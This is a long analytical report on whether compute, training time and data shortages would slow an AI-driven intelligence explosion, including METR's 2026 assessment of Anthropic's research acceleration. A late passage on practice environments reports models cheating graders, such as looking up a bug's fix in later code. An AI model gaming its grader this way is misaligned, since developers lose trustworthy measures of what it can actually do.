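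The formula also assumes that software improves continuously, whereas new models arrive one at a time and may take months to train. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner, and that checking each improvement may take more and more resources. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain in efficiency, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model better. They therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but even a delay would help slow a takeoff.

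Ho and Whitfill think we would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of old data. For example, a company could give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how many useful algorithms they find. It could also check how often methods that succeed in small training runs still work in large ones. But a test at the scale of the leading models requires as much computing power as training one of them, so very few organisations could run it.

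## Computing power for experiments: whether AI researchers would have to wait for it

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of them. The paper's authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a workforce might still make slow progress, because researchers rarely know whether a new training method will work until they train a model with it, which uses chips.

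Suppose a company's research chips can run 1,000 experiments a week, enough for each of its 1,000 researchers to run one. If it had a million AI researchers and the same chips, each could run one experiment every 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. The AI researchers could use the wait to work out which experiments are worth running, and the speed of a takeoff may depend on how much that helps.

### How well labour can replace experiments

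The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, σ is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company increases the computing power it uses per worker. Tadepalli used the same symbol for substitution between research tasks, but here it refers to research labour and experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. The usual formula for combining the two is:

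R = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight given to compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ × L^(1−γ). Doubling both inputs always doubles R.

Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and compute stays there. If σ is 0.5, ten times as much labour raises research effort to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times its original level. Other values give very different results:

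| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | About 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that more, cleverer or faster researchers cannot raise. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so progress slows once effort is near the ceiling.

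Suppose the next doubling of software efficiency would take six months at today's effort, and each later doubling needs twice as much work as the last. With a ceiling of 30, unlimited AI labour would complete the first five doublings in about six months, but the next five would take more than 16 years. With a ceiling of 2, even the first five would take almost eight years. A compute bottleneck could therefore produce a slow takeoff from the start, or a short burst of fast progress followed by a long slowdown.

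Epoch AI researchers used a σ of 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would stop before software became even ten times as efficient. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. And σ tends to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Manufacturers take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in weeks.

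### Two estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research itself. They gathered 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed as prices changed.

Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the simpler version of the model, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make labour and computing power good substitutes.

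The other version counts experiments instead of calculations, because a useful test may have to grow as the company's models grow. Whitfill and Wu divided each company's research compute by the computing power used in its main training runs, which gives the number of full-size experiments it could run. Measured this way, experiments get more expensive over time, even though calculations get cheaper. For example, if computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a full-size experiment becomes ten times as expensive. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

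Both versions reflect a shift in the share of research spending from wages to computing power. If the companies were buying calculations, which were getting cheaper, the shift suggests that they used computing power in place of people. But if they were buying full-size experiments, it suggests that they couldn't do without them, because they spent a growing share on them even as they got more expensive. The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

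The simpler version looks weaker, because if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. Its σ also fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing power. The other version's σ stayed well below 1 in every check.

But both versions depend on a rough guess about research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024,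 and final training runs only 10%.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks "mixed". If σ is below 1, AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute for experiments could cause runaway progress only if a human team of constant size could have done so too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Where computing power enters the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues model AI progress as two feedback loops. In the self-feedback loop, existing algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of each link is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the other. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if:

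self-feedback + (effect of AI capability on the rate of improvement × effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

A shortage of computing power could weaken either link in the core loop. AI needs inference compute (the computing power that runs trained models) to do research and experiment compute to test its ideas, so a shortage of either reduces how much more capable AI speeds up improvement. How far improved algorithms raise AI capability depends on training compute.

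Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-feedback is 0.4 and the two links in the core loop are 0.2 and 4. The total is 0.4 + (0.2 × 4) = 1.2, so progress accelerates. If AI researchers then have to queue for experiments and the first link falls to 0.1, the total drops to 0.8 and progress slows. An acceleration can therefore begin and then stop, which the paper calls a "growth spurt".

Training compute could limit AI progress even if experiments required no compute, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI on a fixed stock of chips eventually stops improving, however good its algorithms become. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they kept buying more chips, and that an AI that couldn't get more chips might look for algorithms that get more out of small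 runs.

The authors also roughly estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, whereas reaching the threshold would have taken about a tenfold gain in productivity. The authors think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

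By this estimate, the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration, though the authors believe it is getting stronger. They had no figures for how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, so they guessed how fast total research effort was growing.

### Getting more from each test

Researchers could run smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, an example Eth and Davidson use in their report for Forethought. If AI researchers could learn as much from runs a tenth of the present size, they could run ten times as many, and the limit on research effort would rise tenfold.

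Predicting how a known design will perform at a larger scale is easier than predicting whether a new design will keep its advantage there. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design, for example, was about four times as large in the bigger training runs. Human researchers already use small tests, so extrapolating from them will remove the computing bottleneck only if researchers keep getting better at it.

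Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. That weakens the ceiling argument, which assumes a fixed supply of experiments. But the efficiency gain doesn't help if the tests have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest models, because a developer that uses the gain to train a bigger model also needs bigger tests.

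In an essay for Forethought, Davidson answers that the world could run far fewer tests of that size than it could ten years earlier, because the largest training runs had grown faster than the total supply of AI computing power. He argues that if such tests were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, but a leading company could have avoided some of the shortage by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips.

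AI researchers with better judgement would waste fewer tests. They could find bugs before a run starts, choose more promising ideas, stop failed runs early and study each result in more depth. Davidson cites a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best. Their median answer was six times. But if nine in ten tests are wasted now, even perfect judgement would make the average test only ten times as useful.

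An experiment by METR, described by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that today's AI agents run out of good ideas early. Agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, and better models may do better.

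Some kinds of progress need few large experiments. Forethought lists better prompts, fine-tuning (a shorter round of extra training) and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work in steps. Even if a bottleneck blocked most of these methods, AI researchers could still set off an intelligence explosion with a single one that allowed enough progress. Nobody knows how much progress these methods allow.

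Davidson's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and he concludes that compute bottlenecks would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion. In the table above, however, the results for 0.83 and 1 already differ threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold. He puts the chance that software alone will raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year at 10–40%, so even he thinks this probably won't happen.

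### The length of training runs

Training takes time as well as chips. The largest training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use efficiency gains to shorten training, but how far they can do so depends on the size of the gains. On the same chips, a run that lasts half as long does half as many calculations. Suppose each generation of AI makes training four times as efficient. The developer can then halve the length of every run and still double the effective compute each time, and a series of runs lasting 12 weeks, 6 weeks, 3 weeks and so on would fit into 24 weeks. If each generation makes training only 1.5 times as efficient, halving the run leaves the next model with a quarter less effective compute than the last. Developers can therefore halve each run and still increase effective compute only while each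 generation more than doubles efficiency.

The current length of training runs is partly a commercial choice. Developers weigh the benefit of finishing early against the price of computing power, and Forethought expects rapid progress to favour shorter runs, because a model that takes months to train might be out of date by the time it is finished. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues mention both methods but say it is unclear how far developers can take them. Three-month runs alone would stretch a takeoff over many years only if the improvement from each generation were modest.

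### An experiment to measure σ

Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiment varies only the researchers' computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies measure σ by randomly varying research teams' labour as well. A simple version would have four groups: one with ordinary resources, one with ten times the labour, one with ten times the computing power, and one with ten times both. With equal weights, the group with only extra labour should progress about 1.8 times as fast as the first group if σ is 0.5, and 4.3 times as fast if σ is 2. The group with only extra computing power would help show whether the weights are equal.

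To settle the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ, the company would also need to run Ho and Whitfill's check of whether discoveries from small training runs still work in large ones. Even the basic comparison would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

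The survey would cost little, but it could hardly settle the value of σ. With equal weights, doubling the labour raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if it is 1 and 1.46-fold if it is 2, and no manager could reliably tell these apart. The differences become obvious only when labour grows tenfold or more. AI labour makes an experiment on that scale affordable, but it would measure what today's AI researchers can do, and better ones might need fewer tests.

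Companies could publish some useful figures without running any experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring leading developers to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers, and the extent to which experiments and training runs slow their progress.

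## How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

Most figures for how much AI speeds up AI research come from the AI companies' own employees. An important exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the extra speed came from AI.

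According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis but did not pay it. Some of the benchmark scores were for unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try for itself.

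METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Growth in AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
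| Growth in AECI under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the benchmark result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, and METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

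METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. All these estimates concern well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far they apply to messier work.

### Causes, bottlenecks and redactions

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

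AI was mainly helping people do research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that counts most directly against a slow takeoff, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and important intermediate measures. METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster.

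The private version of an earlier document contained an estimate that the public version left out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's private central estimate was only just below 2, though Anthropic thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at roughly 2.

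METR noted two possible conflicts of interest: it could lose future access if it criticised the redactions, and one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without the conflict from the job offer reviewed that member's work.

The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

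### Why staff can feel 12 times faster

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were right, the models would not have improved 12 times as fast.

Part of the gap may be error. Kwa (2026), in a METR research note, cites a 2025 trial in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. Some of them were new to the tools, which is probably not true of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic employees for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

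People also do more low-value work when it becomes easy. In another survey, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For example, an engineer who would never have spent a week building a chart of a project's files may ask an AI to do it in ten minutes. The engineer finishes that task much faster, but the chart adds little value for the company.

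The same problem affects counts of code. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. On those assumptions, an eightfold rise in code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The multiplier could be nearer 2 if AI writes longer code than people do for the same job. Kwa's central guess for the effect of coding agents alone was about 2.5.

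A more productive researcher still has to test ideas on chips. Greenblatt suggests a rough formula for this:

speed of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means serial labour. As Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains, AI has multiplied a company's serial labour by four if the company would be equally happy with its AI tools or, instead, with employees who experienced four working hours for every hour on the clock. In the formula, multiplying labour by 12 with the same research compute makes software progress 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast.

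Models also improve because developers train them with more computing power. If that extra computing power supplied half of the earlier progress and kept contributing at the same rate, the overall pace would be (1 + 3.9)/2, or about 2.5 times what it was. So the employees' figure of 12 and METR's figure of 2 could both be roughly right, especially since software improvements get harder to find.

### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

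Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, from METR's doubled pace to the amount of labour needed to produce it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation goes as follows:

1. AI has made overall capabilities progress about twice as fast, and that progress can be treated as growth in effective compute.
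2. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better algorithms had to supply all the extra speed. Progress in algorithms must therefore have sped up by more than 2 times, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.
3. Labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, and extra labour can partly replace compute. If experiment compute stays on its old path, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
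4. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. AI's help therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and after several months the necessary gain may be about tenfold.

The figures in the second step depend on how much of the earlier progress came from algorithms. If half of it did, algorithms would have to improve 3 times as fast to double the total rate of progress, and if two-thirds did, 2.5 times as fast.

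Cotra's tenfold gain means that every researcher does ten days of work in a day. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this through hiring, no matter how many people it hired. She also notes that the gain is close to the 12 times that staff reported in polls, but METR put very little weight on those polls, so the match adds little support.

The third step matters most for takeoff speed. Using Greenblatt's weights instead of equal ones slightly reduces the required labour, to between 3.5 and 7.4 times. But if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, with equal weights and fixed compute, more labour alone could not produce a threefold speed-up.

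Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore takes METR's result as evidence against the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck. He still thinks a bottleneck could appear later, which he always considered more plausible. Of the links in the feedback loop, he revised his view most on how much research labour a more capable AI adds, and less on how much that labour speeds up research. He calls his overall update towards an intelligence explosion moderate and says it "still could go either way".

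If Cotra is right, AI labour has already made up for a relative shortage of experiments, and a takeoff could accelerate without waiting for new chips. She says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project also brought their forecasts forward after METR's report. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a leading company will have AI so good at research that the company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI.

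However, the same arithmetic implies that each further increase in pace takes disproportionately more labour. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, they would have to improve seven times as fast to quadruple the overall pace. That would take 49 times the original labour, even before ideas got harder to find. A developer might get that much labour quickly by running more and better AI researchers. If it could not, the acceleration would fade even though AI was doing far more work than people ever had.

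Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at about a tenfold gain in research productivity by the time of Claude Opus 4.8. A tenfold gain in labour may fall short of that threshold, because labour is only one part of research productivity and the required gain had risen by October as Anthropic's models improved further.

### Growth in research compute

Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more chips. If AI lets a researcher write the code for four experiments a week instead of one, the company has little reason to leave the other three waiting for chips.

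He uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose that AI multiplies research labour by K, and the company multiplies its research compute by the same amount. Then:

gain in the speed of software progress = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

If K is 2, the extra labour multiplies the speed of progress by about 1.46 and the extra compute multiplies it by about 1.37, for a combined factor of 2. Going by the exponents, labour accounts for 55% of this speed-up and compute for 45%. If the 80% that METR attributed to AI is split in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44% and research compute for 36%. Other factors account for the remaining 20%.

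Cotra's answer would be very different if research compute had grown in step with labour. Speeding up algorithms by 2 to 3 times would then have needed only 2 to 3 times the labour at first, instead of 4 to 9. More of the speed-up would have come from chips and less from AI researchers.

METR's confidence about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can give more chips to experiments without growing its main training runs any faster. The interviews offer some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as saying that people can now "spam 10 ideas", and another as saying that only ideas and compute hold them back.

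The weakest assumption is that Anthropic could get more research compute at a constant cost. Memory and advanced chips were scarce in 2026, and a company that takes chips away from paying customers loses revenue. If each doubling of research compute made the next chips more expensive, Anthropic would have bought fewer of them and AI's share of the credit would be larger. By Tadepalli's figures, that share would return to 80% only if the cost rose about 2.5 times with every doubling.

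Davidson disagrees about the facts, saying that only labour has accelerated, not growth in compute. The available spending figures tend to support him. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A steady fourfold increase each year would not by itself explain why progress sped up in October 2025. But the total includes the cost of serving customers, so research compute could have accelerated if Anthropic gave research a bigger share.

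Some of the dispute may be about how to divide credit between AI and compute. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra research compute, because the chips became worth using only once AI could supply enough experiments. That is a reasonable way to explain why progress sped up, but estimating what would happen with a fixed stock of chips requires separating AI's effect from that of the extra compute.

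Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures, a doubled pace with 80% of the speedup due to AI, and calculate that AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (2^0.8). The same calculation with Tadepalli's 44% gives about 1.4 times (2^0.44). If he is right, much of any further acceleration has to come with more research compute. Anthropic can shift chips to research from other uses for a while, which would fit METR's finding of no bottleneck over the next year. Once it has shifted all the chips it can spare, it must wait for memory, turbines and data centres like other companies, which makes a slow takeoff more likely.

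### Time horizons

METR's other main measure, the time horizon, covers models that the public can use. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

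A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated the same rate and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. There was no sign of that slowdown by November.

The trend does not show a doubling of pace either, since growth is only about 1.2 times as fast as under the 131-day doubling time in Tadepalli's October paper. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, and it leaves out the unreleased models that Anthropic's researchers were using. A constant doubling time could also occur with a powerful feedback loop, if AI's growing help offsets the growing difficulty of research.

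Research involves more than long tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Humans could still be needed for such judgement, which could slow a takeoff, though Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

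### A trend or a single step

A year of doubled progress could be the start of a trend or a gain that happens once. The following example supposes that an index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 20 points in the year after:

| What happens next | Points gained from October 2026 to October 2027 | Time to gain 100 points, counted from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress returns to its old pace | 10 | 9 years |
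| The doubled pace continues | 20 | 5 years |
| The pace doubles again every year | 40 | 2.5 years |

METR's result therefore suggests a fast takeoff only if the pace keeps rising. If the pace stays at its new level, a transition that would have taken ten years would take about five.

The case for a one-time jump in progress relies on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that, judging by public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped with Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump occurred because Mythos belonged to a new and larger class of models, so progress might slow again as training compute returned to its trend. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration.

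Evidence from unreleased models makes it less likely that the speed-up was a single step. Including these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, and Mowshowitz thinks they rule out one jump at Mythos. METR's finding about training compute also weakens the suggestion that Mythos was simply bigger. But the record covers only a year, and some gains can last for several models and then end. Davidson thinks part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier.

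If the acceleration was a one-time step, the next few Anthropic models should improve at roughly the rate of 2024 and 2025, even if staff keep reporting large productivity gains. If AI is driving a lasting trend, AECI should keep growing at about twice the old rate or faster. According to Cotra, AI's contribution to labour would have to rise just to maintain the doubled pace. If that contribution stayed flat and progress then slowed, this would support her model and undermine the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year.

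One or two new models probably won't settle the matter, because METR's estimate changes so much with the method of analysis. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, as the best models already get most of the answers right. Scores can't rise much further, so a continuing trend could look like a one-time jump that had ended. Harder tasks, including ones that test judgement, would help avoid this mistake.

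Figures on computing power would help to decide between Cotra and Tadepalli. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research AI performs and how they allocate their computing power. If progress stays fast while research compute keeps to its old trend, AI labour must be the main cause. Much of the pace depends on chips if progress speeds up only when research compute does.

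## Data: whether training material runs short

A developer with enough chips and good algorithms still needs material to train on, and Cunningham and colleagues list data among the inputs whose scarcity could weaken the feedback loop. AI companies use four main kinds:

| Kind of data | How developers get it | Main cost | Can more AI labour produce more of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Copy web pages, books and papers | Collecting, filtering and licensing | No, though AI can rephrase what exists |
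| Expert demonstrations | Pay professionals to do a task step by step | Wages | Partly, for tasks AI can already do well |
| Practice tasks with automatic grading | Build a simulated workplace and a program that scores the result | Engineers, experts and computing power | Yes, if the grading is sound |
| Results from the physical world | Run experiments, robots or products and record what happens | Equipment, people and waiting | Only slightly, because AI can plan the test but can't hurry the result |

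### The stock of human text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The best amount of text grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so a developer with a hundred times the compute wants about ten times the text. The amount people write grows much more slowly.

In a 2022 paper for Epoch AI, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the world had between 4.6 and 17 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and well-filtered web pages. The largest training set already held about 2 trillion words. Training sets were growing by more than 50% a year and the stock of high-quality text by only 4–5%, so the researchers expected developers to use up that stock before 2026.

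Their more optimistic 2024 revision estimated the usable stock of public text at about 400 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets then held 15 trillion and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in just under four years, which fits the revision's central forecast of 2028. The likely range was 2026 to 2032, or a year or two earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

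Villalobos and colleagues saw little hope in adding more human writing. Using private messages and social media posts would delay the shortage by about a year and a half and seriously violate people's privacy. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

The shortage has been milder than the forecasts might suggest. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that limited text already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs and made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been. But other training methods kept up the overall pace, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress doubled is for the following year. By 2024, Villalobos and colleagues themselves thought that developers would probably get round the shortage.

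One way round it is to train on the same text several times. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, finds that as data becomes more expensive, the best plan shifts towards smaller collections and more passes over them. Another is to build a bigger model, which learns more from each token, but the usual formula for a model's prediction error shows how little this can save:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

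N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to past results. In an efficient training run, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would eliminate the A term, so the B term could double without raising the error. With β at about 0.3, the model would then need about a tenth as much text.

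In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads roughly 200 million tokens before adulthood. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens has seen 500,000 times as much. Much more efficient learning is evidently possible, but developers won't achieve it just by making today's models bigger.

### Practice tasks and their price

Reinforcement learning did the most to ease the shortage, because it lets a model generate its own training material by practising. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for Epoch AI, engineers build an environment for the model to practise in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model might have to make a table of revenue by region, which a grader compares with a correct one. The model tries many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts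 that scored well.

A model learns nothing from a task if its attempts all fail or all succeed, because it has no differences between attempts to learn from. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, 64 attempts have about a 73% chance of including at least one success. Developers may discard a task once the success rate reaches about 70%, so they need a steady supply of harder ones.

Most tasks cost $200–2,000 to create. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex program such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that each task uses about $2,400 of computing power during training, which is more than a typical task costs to create. The shortage of text has therefore partly become a need for more chips. Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute major gains in AI capability to developers using more computing power for reinforcement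 learning.

The market grew quickly in 2026:

- Mercor, which hires professionals to produce and judge training material, took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.
- Mercor bought Deeptune, a builder of practice environments, in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*), and raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).
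- Halluminate, a company of nine people that sells environments for financial work, says its revenue is running at tens of millions of dollars a year and that four leading American AI companies are customers (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

The biggest buyers' spending is less clear. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, but the investment firm Wing estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic actually spent tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $1 billion is far less than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026, so money is unlikely to be the main limit.

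Quality is a harder problem. Models find ways to cheat the grader, for example by looking up a bug's solution in a later version of the same code, and engineers have to revise a task many times to prevent this. Experts also need supervision, partly to stop them from using a chatbot to do the work. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for AI developers, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that some of his tasks require experts in attacking AI systems, and that the supply of these experts is limited.

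Expert demonstrations are even harder to expand. Practice often depends on them, because a model that never succeeds at a task has no successful attempts to learn from. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and notes that companies advertise for specialists just to turn old documents into polished Word files. AI can write demonstrations of tasks it already does well, but for other tasks developers need either more experts or AI that learns from fewer examples.

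### When model-written data helps

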